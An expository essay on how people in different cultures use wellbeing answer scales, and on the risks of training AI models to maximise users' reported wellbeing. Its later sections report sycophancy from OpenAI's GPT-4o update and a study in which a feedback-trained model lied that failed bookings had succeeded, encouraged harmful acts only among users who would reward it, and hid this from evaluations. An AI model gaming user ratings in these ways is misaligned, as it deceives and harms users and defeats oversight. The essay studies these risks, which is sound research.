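The best-supported comparisons are between people in the same country who answer in the same language and by the same method. Even then, researchers should check for differences by age, since the flourishing questions seem to work differently for older people. Comparing the direction of an effect in different countries is also fairly safe. If a programme raises life satisfaction in both Brazil and Poland compared with randomly chosen control groups, unequal intercepts can't explain the result.

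Comparing the size of the effect across countries is harder. For the SWLS and the WHO-5 among adults, loadings are similar enough in most countries for rough comparisons. These comparisons are less reliable where the questions distinguish poorly between people with different levels of wellbeing, as they may in Kenya, or where many people already score near the top of the scale. A claim that a programme helps Brazilians twice as much as Kenyans would need better evidence than answers to the same question in both countries.

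Large differences between countries' averages deserve some trust if they appear on several measures with different wording, but small differences in the middle of a ranking do not. Japan's low scores come closest to meeting this standard, since they appear on the SWLS, the flourishing index and yes-or-no questions. None of these studies supports using one cut-off worldwide, such as offering coaching to everyone who answers 4 or less.

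The evidence also has a gap that matters for any AI system trained on changes in its users' answers, because most of the invariance studies surveyed people only once. Sortheix and Weber compared two years but with different participants each time, so they could show that the scale was stable for countries but could not test whether it was stable for individuals. The Global Flourishing Study is starting to provide repeated answers from the same people, but not from people whose assistant had an incentive to change their answers.

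## Do people in different cultures use answer scales differently?

Tests of measurement invariance miss habits that affect every answer alike. To find these habits, researchers can look at how people answer unrelated questions, or ask people in every country to rate the same thing.

### How habits change an average

A response style is a habit of answering that does not depend on what the question is about. People with an extreme style favour the ends of the scale, and people with a midpoint style favour the middle. Acquiescence is a tendency to agree with statements whatever their content. Socially desirable responding means giving answers that make a good impression, so it does depend on the question. The reference-group effect occurs when people rate themselves against those around them, so each country has its own standard.

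Suppose five people rate the statement "I am satisfied with my life" from 0 (strongly disagree) to 10 (strongly agree). The table shows how each bias could change their answers.

| Bias | Five answers | Average | Highest minus lowest |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4, 5, 6, 7, 8 | 6.0 | 4 |
| Extreme style: distances from 5 double, up to the maximum | 3, 5, 7, 9, 10 | 6.8 | 7 |
| Midpoint style: answers move one point towards 5 | 5, 5, 5, 6, 7 | 5.6 | 2 |
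| Acquiescence: everyone adds a point | 5, 6, 7, 8, 9 | 7.0 | 4 |
| Social desirability: nobody admits to less than 6 | 6, 6, 6, 7, 8 | 6.6 | 2 |
| Reference group: people with prosperous neighbours subtract a point | 3, 4, 5, 6, 7 | 5.0 | 4 |

The extreme style raises the average here only because most of the five are above the midpoint. In a country where most people would otherwise answer 3 or 4, the same style would lower the average. An extreme style therefore exaggerates the gap between satisfied and dissatisfied countries, and a midpoint style shrinks it.

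### What comparisons between countries have found

In 1995, Chuansheng Chen, Shin-ying Lee and Harold Stevenson compared how more than 5,000 eleventh-grade students in Japan, Taiwan, Canada and the United States used seven-point scales. The Japanese and Taiwanese students chose the midpoint more often than the North Americans did, and the Americans chose the ends most often. But the differences were too small to change how the countries' averages compared.

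Anne-Wil Harzing's 2006 study of students in 26 countries linked acquiescence and extreme answers to national characteristics such as collectivism and extraversion. Students who answered in English gave more middle answers and fewer extreme ones than those who answered in their native language. Students with better English also gave more extreme answers, so some apparent moderation may be caution in a foreign language. A Polish user who chats with an assistant in English might give a more moderate rating than she would in Polish.

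The number of options also matters. C. Harry Hui and Harry Triandis reported in 1989 that Hispanic recruits to the US Navy gave more extreme answers than other recruits on five-point scales, but not on ten-point ones. This is mildly reassuring for the main life evaluation questions, which have eleven options.

In 2002, Steven Heine and colleagues demonstrated the reference-group effect, in which people rate themselves by comparison with those around them. Experts on the cultures agreed that East Asians were more collectivist than North Americans, but questionnaires didn't show this difference. A Japanese woman who rates how much she values her group's harmony probably compares herself with other Japanese people, who value it too. The expected difference grew when the researchers changed whom participants compared themselves with. It was also larger between people from different cultural backgrounds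 within one country than between people in different countries, presumably because people in the same country shared a standard.

This effect can't fully explain answers about wellbeing, because people in richer countries report much higher life evaluations on average. If people compared themselves only with their compatriots, every country's average would be about the same. But a weaker version of the effect could still hide part of the difference between rich and poor countries.

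People may also learn at school what a number on a scale means. *Adjusting for Scale-Use Heterogeneity in Self-Reported Well-Being* (Benjamin, Cooper and colleagues, 2023) mentions a 2018 study by Márquez-Padilla and Álvarez, who found that countries' average wellbeing answers are related to the pass marks in their schools. Someone whose teachers almost never gave a 9 may consider 7 a very good result.

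### One country in several surveys

*Are international happiness rankings reliable?* shows that a country's answers to the same question often differ between surveys. The World Values Survey and the Global Flourishing Study both ask about life satisfaction, but their rankings of 21 countries correlated at only 0.56. African countries averaged 1.8 points more on the life satisfaction question in the World Values Survey than in the Gallup World Poll. A fixed national style of answering wouldn't explain these differences, because it would shift a country's answers by about the same amount in every survey that asked the same question.

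The effect of wording varies between surveys too. In the Gallup World Poll, life satisfaction and the Cantril ladder ranked countries in almost the same order, with a correlation of 0.92. In the Global Flourishing Study, the correlation was only 0.59, although the survey asked the two questions close together and told people to keep thinking of the ladder. Changes in people's lives probably don't explain the lower correlation, because the Gallup rankings had been stable for years.

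Some people also seem to use only part of the scale. In Kenya and Tanzania, most answers were 0, 5 or 10. Among Tanzanians who put themselves at 0 on the ladder, the number who rated their satisfaction 10 was nearly half the number who rated it 0. A tendency to choose extreme answers can't explain this, because it would push both answers to the same end. The paper suggests that some people may be answering almost at random.

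Rounding of this kind can also distort comparisons within a country. Barrington-Leigh (2024) finds that education strongly predicts who rounds. If people with less schooling more often round an 8 up to a 10, education will seem to do little for life satisfaction. This may help explain why many studies that adjusted for income found that education had little benefit, or even a negative effect.

No single correction for "Egyptian style" or "Kenyan style" would therefore work in every survey. A company would have to estimate how its own users use the answer scale when they respond to its question in its app.

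### From a feeling to a number

The economist Andrew Oswald used the term "reporting function" for the rule by which people turn a feeling into an answer. Researchers can't observe this function for wellbeing because they have no independent measure of the feeling. But they can study it for physical quantities, for example by measuring a sound and asking people to rate its loudness.

*Measuring the Unmeasurable?* (Kaiser and Lepinteur, 2025) explains two separate problems with reporting functions. People may have different functions, so that one person's 6 is another's 7. Even if everybody shared the same function, the steps on the scale might be unequal. For example, going from 9 to 10 might take a much larger improvement in someone's life than going from 5 to 6.

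Unequal steps alone can make it impossible to tell which of two countries is happier on average, according to Bond and Lang (2019), in *The Sad Truth about Happiness Scales*. Suppose ten people in each country say how happy they are:

| | Not too happy | Pretty happy | Very happy | Average, scored 1, 2, 3 | Average, scored 0, 2, 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country A | 1 | 8 | 1 | 2.0 | 1.9 |
| Country B | 3 | 3 | 4 | 2.1 | 1.8 |

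Country B is happier if the steps between answers are equal, but Country A is happier if the step from "not too happy" to "pretty happy" is twice as large as the step from "pretty happy" to "very happy". Both scorings preserve the order of the answers, and the answers provide no basis for choosing one scoring over the other.

The categories are also broad. As Bond points out in an article from Purdue University (2019), people who choose the same one can differ in how intensely they feel. Economists usually deal with this by assuming that happiness follows a bell curve in each country. Bond and Lang reply that the same answers would fit other curves. One way to get such a curve is to replace each person's happiness, h, with e^(ch), which stretches the top of the scale more as c increases. If happiness had an average of μ and a standard deviation of σ, the new average is:

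exp(cμ + ½c²σ²)

The spread of happiness now affects the average. If country A has an average of 1 and a standard deviation of 1, and country B has 0.8 and 1.2, country B has the higher average once c exceeds about 0.91. Even then, happiness in both countries would be less skewed than US incomes. If country A had the larger spread, stretching the bottom of the scale instead would put country B ahead. The ranking stays the same however the scale is stretched in these ways only if the standard deviations are exactly equal.

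Bond and Lang (2018) applied such transformations to happiness data from 59 countries in the World Values Survey. Nigeria came first when they stretched the top of the scale and last when they stretched the bottom. But Mexico and Uzbekistan stayed in the top ten throughout. Bond and Lang note that stretching the bottom gives more weight to the least happy people. The choice of transformation is therefore partly an ethical judgment about how much misery matters compared with joy.

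Ordered probit, a method many economists use to treat answers as ordered categories rather than numbers, doesn't avoid the problem. Fabian et al. (2024) point out that ordered probit and ordinary regression usually rest on closely related assumptions about how people use the scale.

### Replies to Bond and Lang

A result that Bond and Lang can reverse in theory may still hold in practice. In *How threatening are transformations of happiness scales to subjective wellbeing research*, Kaiser and Vendrik (2021) argue that results reverse only if people use the scale in a strongly non-linear way, and that the evidence suggests they use it roughly linearly.

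They also provide a test for whether renumbering the answers can reverse a result. Suppose married people are more likely than single people to answer above 3, above 8 and above every other point on the scale. Then married people have the higher average whatever numbers researchers give the answers, as long as the order stays the same. The comparison between countries A and B fails this test because B has more people who are very happy but also more who are not too happy. Kaiser and Vendrik found that reversals were impossible or implausible for a wide range of characteristics in German data.

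Kaiser and Lepinteur checked how often wellbeing findings would change if people didn't treat the steps on an answer scale as equal. Their experiments indicated that people depart only mildly from equal steps. They then re-ran the regressions in 73 wellbeing papers from leading economics journals. Departures as large as those in the experiments could reverse the direction of about 20% of the results, compared with about 60% if any departure was allowed. The relative sizes of effects were much less secure. For example, the estimate of how much extra income would make up for unemployment could vary tenfold.

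Other replies use evidence from outside the answers:

- Response times say something about differences within a category. Shuo Liu and Nick Netzer argue that people decide faster when they are far from the boundary between two answers, so someone who says "very happy" at once is probably well above it.
- Later behaviour gives a rough check on the size of the steps. In 2022, Caspar Kaiser and Oswald reported that people who gave lower ratings to their jobs, relationships or neighbourhoods were more likely to leave them. The relationship was close to a straight line, which would be surprising if the steps were very unequal.

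Researchers can also compare medians, because stretching the scale does not change which country's middle person is happier.

These are good reasons to trust many findings about what goes with higher satisfaction. The OECD cites several of these reasons in concluding that the data are meaningful for policy. They give weaker support for comparing countries, because most of them depend on people sharing roughly the same reporting function. Comparing medians doesn't help if the middle person in Denmark has a lower standard for "satisfied" than the middle person in Italy. Bond and Lang tested whether groups shared a reporting function wherever their data allowed, and rejected the assumption every time.

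### Corrections based on other answers

The simplest correction is to standardise each person's answers by subtracting their average answer from each one, then dividing by the standard deviation of their answers. If Ana rates her health, job and home 9, 8 and 7, and Beth rates hers 5, 4 and 3, both end up with 1, 0 and −1. This is right if Ana just tends to pick higher numbers, but if her life really is better, the correction removes a real difference. Standardised scores can show which parts of life people in a country are most satisfied with, but not whether they are more satisfied overall than people elsewhere.

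Questionnaires can reduce the effect of acquiescence by pairing statements with opposite meanings. Suppose a woman would rate "I am satisfied with my life" 5 out of 7 and "My life is disappointing" 3. If she adds a point to both because she tends to agree, her answers become 6 and 4. Researchers reverse the second answer by subtracting it from 8, which gives 4, so her average is 5, the same as without the habit. But pairing doesn't correct for a habit of choosing extreme or midpoint answers, and it can't be used with a single question. People may also agree with both statements because they mean both, particularly where traditions present good and bad as inseparable.

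A third method adds response style to the factor model as a second latent variable:

x = τ + λη + γs + ε

Here, s is the person's style and γ (gamma) is its effect on the item. The other symbols are the item's intercept, its loading, the person's satisfaction and the error. Researchers estimate s from control items, ideally a varied set of questions unrelated to satisfaction. Benjamin and colleagues doubt that such questions are easy to find, since satisfaction is related to most things surveys ask about. If cheerful people really are more sociable and more trusting, researchers could mistake their cheerfulness for a habit of agreeing. In a 2019 study by Arthur Stone and colleagues, controlling for response style changed the estimated age patterns in pain and fatigue, but made little difference to the pattern in life satisfaction.

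### Anchoring vignettes

An anchoring vignette is a short description of an imaginary person. Survey respondents rate that person's satisfaction on the same scale they use for their own. If Danes call the imaginary person "satisfied" and Italians call the same person "neither satisfied nor dissatisfied", Danes presumably have a lower threshold for "satisfied". Researchers estimate each country's thresholds from these ratings, then work out how people would have rated themselves if everyone had used the same thresholds.

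*Are Americans Really Less Happy With Their Incomes?* (Kapteyn, Smith and van Soest, 2011) used this method to compare the United States and the Netherlands. Among Dutch participants, 64% were satisfied or very satisfied with their household income, compared with 46% of Americans. But the Americans also expected imaginary families to be less satisfied with their incomes. When a family had half the national median income, 47% of American participants and 27% of Dutch participants thought the family would be very dissatisfied.

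In the model, 61% of the Dutch and 43% of the Americans were satisfied. When the researchers applied the American thresholds to the Dutch, the Dutch share fell to 46%. Different thresholds therefore accounted for about 85% of the gap.

In *Do Danes and Italians Rate Life Satisfaction in the Same Way?*, Angelini, Cavapozzi and colleagues (2011) studied 5,606 people aged 50 and over in ten European countries. More than 90% of Danes were satisfied or very satisfied with their lives, compared with slightly over 60% of Italians. Participants also rated how satisfied two imaginary people would be with their lives. One was Carry, a 72-year-old widow with arthritis who owns her house, plays bridge with friends and lives on about €1,100 a month. Nearly 80% of Danes thought Carry would be satisfied or very satisfied, but fewer than 40% of the French did.

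Denmark ranked first and Italy last before the correction, when the ranking adjusted only for circumstances such as health and wealth. After the correction, there was no reliable difference between the two. The Netherlands moved into first place and the Czech Republic into last, while France, which had been in the bottom three, overtook Denmark. The correlation between the countries' satisfaction ranking and their ranking on the Human Development Index, which combines income, education and life expectancy, rose from 0.58 to 0.90. This is encouraging, but the index leaves out friendship and mood, so it can't establish which satisfaction ranking is right.

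### What vignettes assume

Vignettes work only if two assumptions hold. The first, response consistency, is that people judge the imaginary person by the same thresholds they use for themselves. The second, vignette equivalence, is that everyone pictures the same level of satisfaction when they read the description.

Angelini and colleagues tested both assumptions. In every country, at least 89% of participants ordered the two vignettes in line with the overall ranking, which put Carry above John. This is a weak test of equivalence, because people can agree about who is better off while picturing very different lives. To test response consistency, the researchers narrowed the sample to men who were more and more like John. The correlation between the men's ratings of themselves and of John rose from 0.09 to 0.80. But very few men were left in the final sample, and the correlation would be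 just as high if they all rated themselves a step above John.

There are several reasons to doubt vignette equivalence. A vignette leaves out most of a person's life, and respondents may fill the gaps with details from their own lives. Carry's income has the same purchasing power in every country, but it would make her better off relative to her neighbours in Poland than in Denmark. If Poles rate her satisfaction higher for that reason, the correction will wrongly adjust for leniency and make Poles look less satisfied than they are.

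Kapteyn and colleagues faced a similar difficulty because poor families get more help with housing and local taxes in the Netherlands than in the United States. A formal test rejected vignette equivalence, so they repeated the analysis with one vignette at a time. Their results imply that thresholds explained about three quarters of the gap between the countries when they used the vignette about the richest family, and slightly more than the whole gap when they used the one about the poorest. The conclusion that thresholds matter a great deal still holds, but the size of the correction depends on which vignette the researchers use.

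People may also judge other lives differently from their own. In a companion study of satisfaction with life as a whole, the same three researchers found that Americans and the Dutch gave marriage no weight when they rated imaginary people, even though marriage was associated with their own satisfaction. The study's abstract appears in Blackman's *New Article* (2009).

### Grey circles

Benjamin and colleagues avoid some of these problems by using calibration questions that have nothing to do with wellbeing and should have the same true answer for everyone. In the visual questions, 3,358 American online workers rated from 0 to 100 how dark a circle was, how curvy a line was and how large a region was on an invented map. Other questions used vignettes about narrow subjects such as memory and crime.

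One person's answers were roughly a straight-line function of another's:

answer = a + bh

Here h is the answer an average participant would give, a (the "shifter") moves all of a person's answers up or down, and b (the "stretcher") spreads them out or squeezes them together. If a is 20 and b is 0.7, someone who answers 83 means what the average participant means by 90, because (83 − 20) / 0.7 = 90.

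With only 18 calibration questions, a and b are too uncertain to correct one person's answers like this, so Benjamin and colleagues correct statistics for groups instead. When they allowed for random errors and differences in scale use, their estimate of the variation in wellbeing between people fell by more than half. The links between life satisfaction and characteristics such as age and income barely changed, but several of the links between anxiety and these characteristics changed more. People differed less in how they used the part of the scale around the average life satisfaction answer than in how they used the part around the average anxiety answer.

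Benjamin and colleagues estimate that about three fifths of the differences in scale use come from habits common to all questions. The rest are specific to particular subjects, so circles can't reveal them. Habits can also change. When people answered again about seven weeks later, nearly 90% of the variation in the stretcher had persisted, but only about half of the variation in the shifter had, so comparing a person's answers with her own earlier ones doesn't remove all differences in scale use. All the participants lived in the United States, so there is no estimate yet of how much this method would change countries' averages.

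### How much of the difference between countries is scale use?

Estimates of how much scale use explains the differences between countries' answers range from almost none to all. Chen's team found that response styles made no difference to comparisons of averages. The answers of immigrants, discussed earlier, suggest that people who leave a country keep roughly 10% to 25% of its advantage or disadvantage on the ladder. That share includes any lasting effect on how they feel as well as on how they use numbers. The vignette studies attribute most of the gap between Americans and the Dutch, and all of the gap between Danes and Italians, to scale use.

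These results can be reconciled because living conditions differ far more between the richest and poorest countries than between Denmark and Italy. A large shift in how people use the scale can be a small share of the gap between rich and poor countries, yet the same shift could explain the whole difference between Denmark and Italy. Between similar countries, scale use could plausibly explain anything from a small part of the gap to all of it. It probably explains less than half of the largest gaps in the world, but even that is uncertain because immigrants may adopt local habits of answering, and the vignette studies compared only rich and middle-income countries.

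Correcting for differences in scale use can also remove real differences in wellbeing. Suppose Danes rate John highly because they expect a widower with a bad heart to cope, and this outlook helps Danish widowers cope. Their high ratings of their own lives would then be accurate, but a vignette correction would treat the outlook as leniency and remove a real advantage. Similarly, a woman who feels dissatisfied because her neighbours are richer isn't misreporting her satisfaction, even though she would have felt differently in a poorer town.

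Calibration questions can help to separate the two cases. Someone who gives high numbers to both grey circles and her own life probably tends to choose high numbers, and correcting for that tendency loses little. In Benjamin's survey, average wellbeing answers correlated at only 0.12 with average answers to the visual questions, but at 0.39 with average answers to the vignettes. The stronger correlation could come from habits specific to wellbeing questions, from people imagining their own circumstances in the vignettes, or from a cheerful outlook that affects how they see every life, including their own. Researchers who corrected for the whole correlation would risk removing some of the wellbeing they want to measure.

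## What goes wrong when an AI maximises a score that is not comparable?

Differences in how people use a scale can make some decisions wrong without affecting others. Economists worked out decades ago which decisions require which comparisons between people. In 1951, Kenneth Arrow asked how to rank options for a society using only each person's ranking of them. He proved that with three or more options, no method can meet four conditions that seem mild. The method must work whatever people prefer, respect unanimous preferences, rank any two options using only people's rankings of those two, and not let one person always get her way.

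Amartya Sen later traced the problem to missing information. A person's ranking doesn't show how much an option would benefit her, or whether she is already better off than her neighbour. Roberts (2006) explains in *Social Choice Theory and the Informational Basis Approach* that knowing how strongly each person prefers an option doesn't help either if those strengths can't be compared between people. A company that pools its users' rewards is therefore comparing them, even if it hasn't thought about how.

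### Which comparisons each rule needs

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* distinguishes comparisons of levels (who is better off), units (whose gain or loss is larger) and zeros (whether someone is above or below a fixed line). Different rules for combining people's wellbeing require different types of comparison.

| Rule | What must be comparable between people |
|---|---|
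| Choose the best option for one person | Nothing |
| Maximise the total | Units |
| Help the worst off first | Levels |
| Minimise the number of people below a line | The line, which must mark the same condition for everyone |
| Maximise a total that gives extra weight to the badly off | Units, levels and the zero point |

The last rule is the most demanding. Suppose a government counts the square root of each person's wellbeing, so that gains matter more to people who have little. Moving one person from 0 to 1 then counts for 1, while moving another from 4 to 6 counts for only 0.45. If researchers had numbered the same scale from 5 upwards, the first move would be from 5 to 6 and count for 0.21, and the second would be from 9 to 11 and count for 0.32. The government would now help the better-off person, although nothing about either life has changed. To apply this rule, it needs to know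 where the true zero is, which life satisfaction surveys cannot establish.

Choosing for one person doesn't require her scores to be comparable with anyone else's. If Nadia would answer 8 after staying in Cairo and 6 after moving to Dubai, staying is better by her own judgement, whatever a Dane would mean by an 8, as long as she uses the scale the same way in both cases. If the outcomes are uncertain, each step on her scale must also represent the same change in wellbeing. An even chance of 5 or 10 has a higher average than a certain 7, but it may not be the better bet if her step from 9 to 10 is tiny.

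An assistant never sees both of Nadia's futures, so it has to predict them from the answers of other people who stayed or left. If people who move abroad start answering more cautiously because they now use the app in English, the assistant will underestimate how good moving would be for her. A decision that affects only one person can therefore still depend on comparisons between people.

### An error of units and an error of levels

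As with the shifter and stretcher that Benjamin and colleagues estimated, suppose people turn their satisfaction into an answer like this:

reported = a + b × true

Suppose groups A and B are the same size, and b is 1 in group A and 0.5 in group B. The company can afford only one of two projects. The first would raise true satisfaction in group A by 0.6 points, and the second would raise it in group B by 1 point.

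| | True gain | b | Reported gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project for group A | 0.6 | 1 | 0.6 |
| Project for group B | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

An AI that maximises the reported total chooses the project for group A and gives up 0.4 points of real improvement per person. The value of a makes no difference because it is included in the answers both before and after the project.

Now suppose b is 1 in both groups, but people in group A report their wellbeing as one point lower than it is. Their true level is 6 and they answer 5, while people in group B are at 5.5 and answer 5.5. An AI that helps the worst off first would send help to group A, although group B is worse off. This bias would do no harm if the AI maximised the total instead.

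Both errors can affect how resources are allocated. A company can remove the error of levels by randomly assigning users in each country to one of two models, because the country's baseline score is then the same for both. The error of units remains, because a point can still represent more wellbeing in one group than in another. If one model is better for group A by 0.6 points and the other is better for an equally large group B by 1 point, the company will launch the second. That is the wrong choice if a point represents twice as much wellbeing in group A.

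In training, the two groups compete only where the model has to treat them alike. Suppose frank advice helps group A and tactful advice helps group B. A model that can tell the groups apart can learn to be frank with A and tactful with B, and the difference in b does little damage. But many of a model's defaults apply to everyone, especially early in a conversation, when it knows little about the user. Those defaults will tend to suit the group whose answers change the most.

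### Why maximising a score is harder on it than studying it

A researcher who surveys 10,000 people can tolerate a lot of random error, because most of it cancels out in the average. A system that picks the highest-scoring option can't, because errors affect which option it picks.

Suppose a developer tries out many versions of an assistant, and each version's measured effect is its true effect plus an error. If both follow bell curves centred on zero, the best estimate of a version's true effect is:

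measured effect × Vₜ / (Vₜ + Vₑ)

Vₜ is the variance of the true effects and Vₑ is the variance of the errors. If the two are equal, a version that seems to raise satisfaction by 2 points probably raises it by only about 1. The developer still gains something by choosing it.

Training makes an error in the score worse when the model can reproduce the error's cause. For example, users might rate their wellbeing higher if the assistant has just reminded them of everything that went well this month. This would be a minor question-order effect in a survey, but a model trained on the ratings will learn to give such reminders more often because they raise its reward.

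Improving people's lives is harder than changing how they answer a wellbeing question. Anderson and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which people readily followed personal advice from AI but were no better off for it. They also point out that data on outcomes weeks later are sparse and noisy, which makes it hard to work out which reply caused them. If good advice raises scores by a tenth of a point and a change in how people answer raises them by half a point, training will mostly reinforce the second.

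### Ways to raise a score

If the average answer rises from 6 to 7, at least four things could have happened:

- Users' lives have improved. For example, the assistant has helped people find work.
- Users report differently. The assistant calls every pleasant afternoon "a perfect ten", and they have picked up the habit.
- The company has different users. If four people answer 3, 5, 7 and 9, the average is 6. If the first one gives up on the assistant, the average of the others is 7.
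- Users want different things. The assistant has talked people out of ambitions they were failing to achieve.

Following the same people over time only partly prevents changes in who responds from distorting the score. Suppose half of 100 users gain a point and half lose one, so the average change is zero. If half of those who lost a point ignore the follow-up message, the company sees an average gain of 0.33. An assistant that annoyed dissatisfied users enough to make them leave would therefore raise its score.

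The fourth is the hardest to judge. A good counsellor may help a man who will never walk again to want things he can still have, and few people would call that cheating. But the same technique could make a woman content to eat last. The score would rise in both cases, even though theories of wellbeing differ on how to treat such adaptive preferences.

### A pull towards the culture that scores highest

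These possibilities become more troubling when one objective covers the whole world. Suppose people's lives in two cultures are equally good, at a true 6. People in the first culture like to speak well of their lives and answer 7, while people in the second think it proper to mention what still needs work and answer 5. The assistant could gain two points per person in the second culture, without improving anything, by getting them to talk about their lives the way people in the first do.

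This could happen without anyone intending it. Users would give higher answers after replies that encouraged them to be proud of what they have and to stop dwelling on their faults, so training would make such replies more common. Subtracting each person's earlier answer wouldn't help, because the company would be rewarding the change in how they answer. Some of the questions would strengthen this incentive. For example, a Japanese user who values constant self-improvement has good reason to reject the statement that she would change almost nothing about her life, so an assistant rewarded for her total score would do better if she cared less about improving.

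Which culture's users an AI makes others resemble would depend on the wellbeing question used to score it. Swedes rank far higher for life evaluation than for meaning, so an AI rewarded for raising life evaluation might make users elsewhere more like Swedes. If it were rewarded for raising meaning instead, Swedes might become more like users elsewhere.

Moving towards a high-scoring culture isn't always bad. People there may be more satisfied because they are freer or have closer friendships, and others may be glad to learn from them. But the assistant would be rewarded just as much for spreading a habit of speech as for spreading a good idea. Nobody has yet observed an AI system shifting a culture in this way, so this is a prediction based on how training works.

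### Assistants trained on approval

No published study seems to have tested how a deployed assistant trained on a wellbeing score behaves in several cultures. The closest evidence comes from assistants trained on a simpler score based on whether users like a reply.

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. Users soon found it sycophantic, meaning it flattered them and agreed when it shouldn't have. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model also validated people's doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. The company began to withdraw the update three days after releasing it.

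The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The episode therefore doesn't isolate the effect of the ratings, but it does show how hard such a problem can be to notice. The automated tests generally looked good, and the users who tried the model in advance seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the positive results and launched it.

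In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would instead give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. That would bring OpenAI closer to the imaginary company's objective. It also said that a single default personality could not suit 500 million weekly users in every culture. Long-term satisfaction is a better target than a thumbs-up, but averaging either one over those users requires comparisons between them, which OpenAI's statement doesn't discuss.

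Other developers have faced similar pressures. *Optimizing Sparse Outcomes Through Dense Behavioral Signals via Value-Guided Preference Distillation* (2026) describes a system by Han and colleagues that learned to predict which replies real users would react to positively. Positive reactions rose when the system went live, but the developers had to balance this gain against the model's tendency to exploit the reward in ways that reduced helpfulness and safety.

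Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) deliberately created this kind of problem in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They trained a small model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, on ratings from simulated users. These users gave error messages bad ratings, so the trained model told them that failed flight bookings had succeeded. In conversations modelled on therapy, it encouraged users who wanted to use drugs or commit violence.

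In one experiment, only 2% of the simulated users would reward harmful encouragement. The model learned to recognise these users from details of their background and gave harmful encouragement only to them, while giving the others appropriate advice. Its scores on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity were no worse than before training. When the researchers used a second model to remove harmful conversations from the training data, the booking assistant stopped lying about failed bookings but started talking users out of travelling, for example by asking whether they really wanted to go to New York in this weather.

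These users were simulated, and Williams and colleagues accept that most real people would not rate replies as the simulated users did. But the result is worrying for an objective that covers many cultures. If people in one country gave higher scores when an assistant flattered them, a model could learn to flatter only them, and an evaluation that averaged over all countries could easily miss this. Reading the model's reasoning might not expose the problem either, because when the researchers let the trained models write out their reasoning, the models almost always justified harmful advice by appealing to the user's wellbeing.

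### Three weeks with a flattering assistant

In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 1,364 Americans to a sycophantic assistant, a neutral one, one that challenged their views, or no assistant. Those with an assistant discussed a personal matter with it every other day for three weeks.

On immediate measures, people felt more understood by the sycophantic assistant than by the others, found the conversations more helpful and felt better afterwards. But over the three weeks, its users were less satisfied with their real-life social interactions than people who had the neutral assistant (an average of 5.51 versus 5.70 on a 7-point scale). In a separate study, 500 people tried all three assistants without knowing which was which, and 54.6% wanted to carry on with the sycophantic one.

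The effect on social satisfaction is small, and the researchers had preregistered the measure as exploratory. Even so, training on how people felt after a conversation would have favoured the assistant that left them slightly less happy with their friends.

The drop may reflect a change in how people judged their relationships. People with the sycophantic assistant spent no less time with others, but they felt only 0.13 points more understood by humans than by the AI, compared with 0.56 points for people with the neutral assistant. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that effortless understanding from an AI may lead people to expect more from human relationships. If so, the participants' friends may have behaved as before while the participants rated them by a higher standard. The assistant would then have changed how people use the scale within three weeks. The experiment can't rule out that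 the relationships themselves got worse, and because it involved only Americans, it doesn't show whether people elsewhere would react in the same way.

### Language models as estimators of wellbeing

A developer could have a model predict users' answers instead of waiting weeks for them. Anderson and colleagues suggest training a model to estimate a conversation's eventual outcome from its first part. The assistant would then learn from the predictions, including any errors in them.

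In *Large Language Models Predict Human Well-being*, Pataranutaporn, Powdthavee and colleagues (2025) tested how well general-purpose models estimate life satisfaction. The study later appeared in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, according to MIT Media Lab's *Simulating human well-being with large language models*. The researchers took 1,000 people from each of 64 countries in the World Values Survey and described each person's characteristics, including age, income, health, religion and country, to four models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google. The models then estimated each person's life satisfaction.

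The models' estimates were off by 1.57 to 1.80 points on average. A simple regression was off by 1.37, though it had the advantage of learning from other participants' real answers. The models were least accurate for very dissatisfied people, the ones a company would most want to find.

The errors also differed by region. The models overestimated life satisfaction in sub-Saharan Africa, particularly in Ethiopia, Kenya, Nigeria and Zimbabwe, and underestimated it in Latin American countries such as Mexico and Colombia. After adjustment for people's circumstances, real answers ranged from 2.1 points below the American level in some countries to 1 point above it in others, but the models' estimates for most countries were within half a point of the United States. A programme that used these estimates to find the least satisfied people would tend to miss Ethiopians.

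The models also made an error of units. In the survey, income made more difference to life satisfaction in less developed countries than in more developed ones, but the models predicted nearly the same difference in both. They would therefore underestimate how much extra money helps people in poor countries.

When the researchers told Anthropic's model that people in sub-Saharan Africa are typically less satisfied, its estimates for the four African countries improved but were still too high. Its estimates for Latin America also changed, although the researchers hadn't mentioned that region.

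All of this assumes that people's own answers are accurate. If some of the gap between Mexico and the United States comes from how Mexicans use the scale, a model that ignores the gap could be closer to their real wellbeing. But the models were not correcting for scale use. Pataranutaporn and colleagues found that the models were less accurate in countries with lower incomes and less internet access, which suggests that their training data contained less about those countries.

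Newer models still have this problem. In *Large Language Models Substantially Compress Well-Being Dispersion*, Powdthavee (2026) gave six current models descriptions of 93,901 people in 66 countries and territories. The models correctly estimated that richer people are more satisfied on average and that poorer people's answers vary more. But among people with similar incomes, the estimates varied far less than the real answers. The spread was 24% smaller with Gemini 3.8 Flash and about 60% smaller with GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5.

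Estimates like these could be good enough for ranking groups but not for applying a fixed cut-off. If the average is 7 and a model shrinks every difference from it by 60%, someone who would answer 3 gets an estimate of 5.4, so she wouldn't qualify for coaching for people at 4 or below. Ordinary regressions shrink differences too, because no description contains everything that makes one person happier than another. Powdthavee concludes that estimates from language models can suggest where satisfaction varies most, but can't replace asking people.

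### Language models as judges

Developers can also have a model grade the assistant's replies instead of relying on users' answers. But judge models have biases, so using the same one worldwide does not guarantee a common scale.

*JuICE* (2026), which tests whether judge models notice cultural mistakes, cites earlier work by Son and colleagues in which judges often gave middling scores in languages with little training text. This is the midpoint style again, with a smaller b for those languages. If a good reply beats a bad one by four points in English but only two in Amharic, training on those scores will improve the assistant's English more than its Amharic.

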